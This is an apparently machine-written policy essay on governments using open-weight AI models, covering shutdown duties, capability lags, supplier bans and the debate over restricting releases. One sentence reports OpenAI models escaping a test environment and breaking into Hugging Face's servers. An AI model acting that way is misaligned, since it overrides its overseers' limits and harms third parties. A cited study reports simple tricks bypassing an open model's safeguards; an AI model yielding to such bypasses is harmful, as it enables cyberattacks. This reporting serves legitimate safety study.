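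A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which has no shutdown clause. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Governor of California, 2025) presents the law as a way to build public trust while leaving room for innovation.

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to putting the duty on users. It requires that people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it, for example with a stop button. However, an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed the EU's rules for high-risk systems (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

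Those rules wouldn't apply to military use anyway, because *Article 2* of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes." The exclusion applies whether a ministry or a contractor runs the system, and whether or not anyone has modified it. *Recital 24*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, explains the exclusion by citing the EU treaties and the special character of defense policy, which is subject to public international law.

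The word "exclusively" means that if a defense ministry shared a system with the ordinary police, the police's use would not obviously be exempt. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* argues that other laws may narrow the exclusion, and that national security is hard to separate from public security in practice. The exclusion covers AI systems, but the Act places separate duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, according to the European Commission's summary. A company that offers an open model to everyone in Europe probably still has those duties even if one of its users is an army.

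A legislature that wanted someone to be able to stop a government's AI could assign that duty to whoever runs the machines. For a hosted model, that is the developer or a cloud company. An integrator that administers the system could accept the duty by contract, provided that the agency gives the order to stop. For an open model on an agency's own hardware, only the agency could take it on. Congress could require each agency to name an official who has the authority and passwords to stop a given model, and to report serious faults to the model's developer. NSPM-11 wouldn't prevent this, because it restricts companies and adversaries, not the government's own officials.

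## The developer's remaining choice, whether to release the next model

An official with the power to stop an agency's AI would work for the government, so the developer's strongest remaining power is to decide whether to publish the weights of its next model. An agency can keep using its copy of an open model indefinitely, but newer models surpass it. If the developer doesn't publish the next model's weights, the agency has to keep the old model, find another supplier or accept the developer's terms for a closed one.

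### How far behind a copy falls

Withholding the next model puts pressure on an agency only if the agency's copy falls behind quickly enough to matter. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap between open and closed models in days, using an index the testing firm Artificial Analysis built to compare models over time. For each open model, Raschka found the first date when a publicly available closed model had matched or beaten its score.

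On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had 337, a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 and was 177 days behind. The real gaps may be larger, because developers may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

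Any particular copy falls another day behind each day. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published it on November 4. If an agency installed Ergo in December and nobody published a better open model, the agency would be almost a year behind by June 2027.

The gap in cybersecurity seems to be wider. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a similar method with a separate cybersecurity index from the research group Epoch AI. The top open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI published this figure on October 16, 2026. In May, its *Open-weight models* had put the general gap at four months on average.

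The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests on an earlier Z.ai model, GLM-5.2. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older on 70 short security tasks, with five attempts at each. AISI also had models attack simulated company networks. On a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than tasks. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months between open and closed models, so open models had been catching up.

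Other testers found almost no gap. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that two security companies had rated GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models at investigating attacks and finding vulnerabilities. The measured gap also depends on the test. Across 17 tests, *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model for a public test, on purpose or not, so the private figure is probably closer to what an agency would notice in its own work.

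### Which work a lag affects

Amazon (2026) published a long table of scores when it released Ergo on December 1, and a few of them show how uneven the gap is.

| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA 1.0 (professional work) | 86.2 | 89.0 | 78.7 | 84.4 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 74.2 | 77.9 | 3.7 | 75.2 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 (scientific computing) | 21.3 | 35.7 | 0.2 | 70.2 |
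| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's private test of very long tasks) | 20.5 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 72.6 |

Amazon ran most of these tests itself and was selling its own model, so its comparisons with rivals deserve some caution. Nvidia's Nemotron may have scored near zero partly because it was hard to get working with the test software. But Amazon had no obvious reason to exaggerate how far Ergo trails Claude.

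An agency would hardly notice the lag in ordinary office work. A model that can summarize a maintenance manual today will do it equally well in 2028. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open and closed models can both handle tasks that take a person less than eight hours, and that open models become able to handle longer tasks about four months after closed models. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but its estimate fits Amazon's results fairly well.

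The lag matters more when an agency wants a model to work alone for a long time, such as on a large software project. It also matters for some work with images. Epoch AI found open models about seven months behind on a test of assembling furniture from photographs. Ergo can't read images at all, according to KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026), so an Army mechanic couldn't show it a photograph of a broken part.

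A lag probably does the most harm in cyber operations, because the agency has an opponent. If a closed model can find a flaw in a widely used program, the program's owner may fix it before an open model can find it. Anthropic gave trusted defenders early access to its Claude Mythos Preview model for this purpose, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. An army using a model six months old would have fewer flaws left to exploit when attacking, and might miss flaws its opponent already knew about when defending.

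Ergo was 175 days behind when Amazon published it, which conflicts with Hegseth's rejection of models that are months old. But Scale AI was still offering models built on Llama 3 to the military almost two years after Meta released it. Customers evidently accept a long lag when an old model meets their needs.

### Who publishes American weights

Nvidia has the clearest reason of any supplier to keep releasing open models. It sells the chips they run on, so a free model can bring in hardware sales. It announced Nemotron 4 Super on December 1, 2026, the same day as Ergo. Nvidia also publishes much, but not all, of the data behind its Nemotron models, according to *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026). That makes Nemotron easier to examine than most open models, even if Amazon's scores for the previous generation look poor.

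Amazon's release of Ergo was a surprise because the company had closed its main AI lab in July. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters and uses 55 billion at a time. One copy at 8 bits needs 1,100 gigabytes of memory, which requires two servers with eight H100s each. In Lambert's *Podcast #21* (2026), co-host Florian Brand said Amazon had chosen a revenue-sharing license with an added acceptable use policy, and that such licenses were becoming more common. If such a policy forbids any lawful military use, a defense agency would need a waiver to satisfy Hegseth's January memo. Amazon could easily grant one, since it also sells cloud services to the Pentagon.

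OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, and it is the only OpenAI model in Lambert's October 2026 timeline of important open releases. Lambert told Interconnects that gpt-oss was very hard to use at first but became one of the most popular models of all time. An agency that builds on gpt-oss depends on OpenAI deciding to publish a successor, and OpenAI makes its money from closed models.

Reflection AI had a Pentagon agreement for classified networks in May 2026, before it had published a model. Its first model, Beam, introduced on October 5, scored 42.0 on the software engineering test in Amazon's table, well below Ergo's 74.2. Inkling 2 Small, released in November by Thinking Machines, another American start-up, scored 67.3. Lambert doubts Reflection's plan to build one excellent model and sell it for use on customers' own machines, because a developer could sell a closed model the same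 way.

After Llama 4, Meta moved to its Muse family and kept some of those models closed. Existing Llama licenses continued and every copy still worked, but agencies that wanted a newer model from Meta had to wait for the company to publish one. Meta did publish Muse Glimmer, which is small, and the larger Muse Spark Open, which scored well below Ergo on most of Amazon's tests. The shift to closed models was therefore only partial, and it seems to have had nothing to do with military use. This suggests that commercial decisions may affect agencies more than a developer's principles do.

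### Chinese models in US agencies

The best open models are mostly Chinese, and American defense agencies can't freely use them. The clearest rule is in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which President Trump signed in December 2025. Congress told the Pentagon to remove from its systems AI developed by DeepSeek and its parent, the investment fund High-Flyer. The ban also covers some other developers tied to China. Because the ban is based on who developed the model, running DeepSeek's weights on an air-gapped American server doesn't seem to avoid it.

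Civilian agencies first set their own rules. NASA, for example, told staff in early 2025 not to use DeepSeek. Lambert wrote in *6 months to live for open models* (July 2026) that many sources had described White House discussions about an executive order on open models, which would probably affect Chinese models and government uses.

The relevant gap for the Pentagon is therefore closer to Ergo's six months than to Kimi's three. The ban also gives American developers more influence, because it removes their strongest competitors from the Pentagon's options. If Amazon, Nvidia and a few others all stopped publishing weights, the Pentagon would have to turn to companies in allied countries, such as Mistral in France.

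### Whether a refusal would work

If one developer refused to release its next model, probably little would change. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms for Claude, other companies replaced it within months, and an open developer is even easier to replace because its rivals' models are free to download. The suppliers also publish models for different reasons. Nvidia wants to sell chips, while Amazon wants to sell chips and cloud services. To have much effect, they would all have to agree that withholding a model was worth the lost business.

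Withholding the next model from the Pentagon would also mean withholding it from hospitals and universities. A company selling a closed model can turn down one customer, but a developer that publishes weights can't stop a particular army from downloading them. The developer could instead release the model under a license that restricts its use, but it would then face the weaknesses of such restrictions.

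A government might also train its own model. The Pentagon is already bringing models into environments it controls, and public institutions elsewhere have trained complete models. Mozilla describes a Swiss consortium that used public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code. Lambert said his institute, AI2, could train decent models on a budget of around $100 million but was "totally falling behind the frontier." A large defense ministry has far more money than that, but it would still need the researchers and chips, and Lambert wasn't sure that a government could succeed even with something like the Manhattan Project. A ministry could probably train a useful model this way, but not one as capable as the latest Claude.

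It could also continue training the last open model it had. That would help with military knowledge and particular tasks, as the Army and EdgeRunner found, but would be much less likely to close a large gap on long, difficult tasks.

The government might instead compel a developer to deliver a model. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, so the courts didn't have to decide whether he could. The act lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other business. It fits best when the company already sells the product, so an order to hand over finished weights would probably be easier to defend than one to train a new model or remove its safeguards. In either case, the government would want the developer's help afterwards, and the developer's engineers could resign rather than provide it.

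A refusal is therefore most useful to a developer that is clearly ahead, on work where no older or rival model is good enough. Some closed developers fit that description better than any current publisher of American open weights does.

### Demand and money

In March 2026, Dean Ball and Nathan Lambert discussed whether anyone would keep paying for open models. Ball thought the dispute with Anthropic had increased demand, because American companies might now share foreign governments' fear that Washington could interfere with their supplier. He said open models had "never had a more favorable demand picture" but wasn't sure the demand would lead to supply.

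Lambert's answer was mostly about cost. Companies often give away one product to sell another, as Nvidia does with Nemotron. Lambert doubted they would keep doing so once building the product cost closer to a trillion dollars than a hundred million. To fund another institute like AI2, Lambert expected to have to befriend a billionaire or spend years persuading large companies to contribute a few million dollars each. Ball suggested sovereign wealth funds and public pension funds as funders. Some people expect a global consortium to build open models eventually, but Ball thought that would probably be bad for the world because AI would become something like a public service.

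Ball and Lambert expected the gap between open and closed models to widen. By December it hadn't clearly widened, at least on public tests. Epoch AI's average for the gap was three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, and Raschka's figure for December was three. Amazon's scores on very long tasks suggest that Ball and Lambert may yet be right about the most demanding work.

Amazon's release is some evidence that customer demand can lead developers to release open models. According to Lambert in December, Amazon's chief executive had told investors that customers wanted a good open model they could control and worried about depending on China. But Lambert wanted to know whether the revenue-sharing licenses were bringing in money, which would help determine whether such releases continue. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert predicted that open models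 would spread mainly in repetitive, automated tasks. If so, agencies can expect a steady supply of open models for paperwork and perhaps a less reliable supply for intelligence analysis or cyber operations.

Ball later joined OpenAI and became more critical of open models. In July 2026 Ball argued that they discourage investment in better ones, and that a world dominated by them could end in "full AI communism," as Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reported. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* noted that Ball personally supported open models but now worked for a company they threatened. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, replied that if closed models stay much better, customers will keep paying for them, and if customers switch, that is ordinary competition. Stout's argument is right about the market as a whole, but it doesn't settle who will pay to train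 the next open model.

### The dispute over restricting releases

The release decision may not stay with the developer. In July, Lambert warned that the US government might ban or indefinitely delay open models much stronger than GLM-5.2, probably within six months. The government had begun checking the strongest closed models before release. At a June meeting about that program, a Reflection representative asked for capability-based exemptions for open models.

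The pressure increased after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July. On July 22 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the government had information that Moonshot had built the model by training on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model at industrial scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were possible. Stout pointed out that the alleged misconduct involved deceptive access to a closed model and restricted Nvidia servers, neither of which depends on publishing weights.

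Industry responded on July 24 with a public letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its signers included Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Palantir, Scale and EdgeRunner, but not Anthropic. They acknowledged that open weights carry risks but opposed restrictions. They argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outside researchers can find and repair more faults when they have the weights.

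The case against release has become stronger as the models have improved. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks by itself. In simulated tests, simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, while the same tricks failed against protected versions of Claude. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates.

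Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai had delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights to do more safety work. Delaying a release is a milder step than withholding the model. It gives defenders more time, but in this case it evidently didn't produce safeguards that held.

Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and would benefit if the government restricted open ones. Lambert accuses the company of using complaints about Chinese copying to seek such restrictions. Many signers of the industry letter, by contrast, would lose money from restrictions. Artzi (2026) complained in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that self-interest on all sides had kept the debate shallow. But AISI, which has no model to sell, also concluded that publishing a dangerous model creates a risk that nobody can reverse.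 It sees the lag between closed and open models as the time defenders have to prepare, so a short lag is bad for them, though it helps an agency using open weights.

The strongest argument against an American ban is that the criminals it was meant to stop could still download a model published in China, as Lambert notes. Closed developers have had failures too. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, where much of the world downloads open models.

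The government also has limited legal tools. Stout explains that putting a Chinese company on the Commerce Department's Entity List restricts what Americans may export to it, but doesn't stop them from downloading its models. An emergency order against a free model file might fail because the relevant statute exempts informational materials. Courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. A ban on government purchases has a stronger legal basis, so the government can limit what its own agencies use more easily than what the public downloads.

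By September, Mozilla had reported that Washington debated a ban and decided against it. Industry was still worried in December, when the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked Congress to preserve access to open models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

A government may reasonably want open weights for itself and limits on them for everyone else. Nobody can remotely switch off a copy of the weights, which protects the government from its supplier but also prevents it from disabling a criminal's copy. It could restrict public releases and ask developers for private copies, but then foreign governments and small agencies would lose the protection that public weights give them, and outside researchers would lose the chance to test the models. The developer would regain some influence, because it would know which agencies had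 its weights and could refuse one of them the next version without withholding it from everyone.
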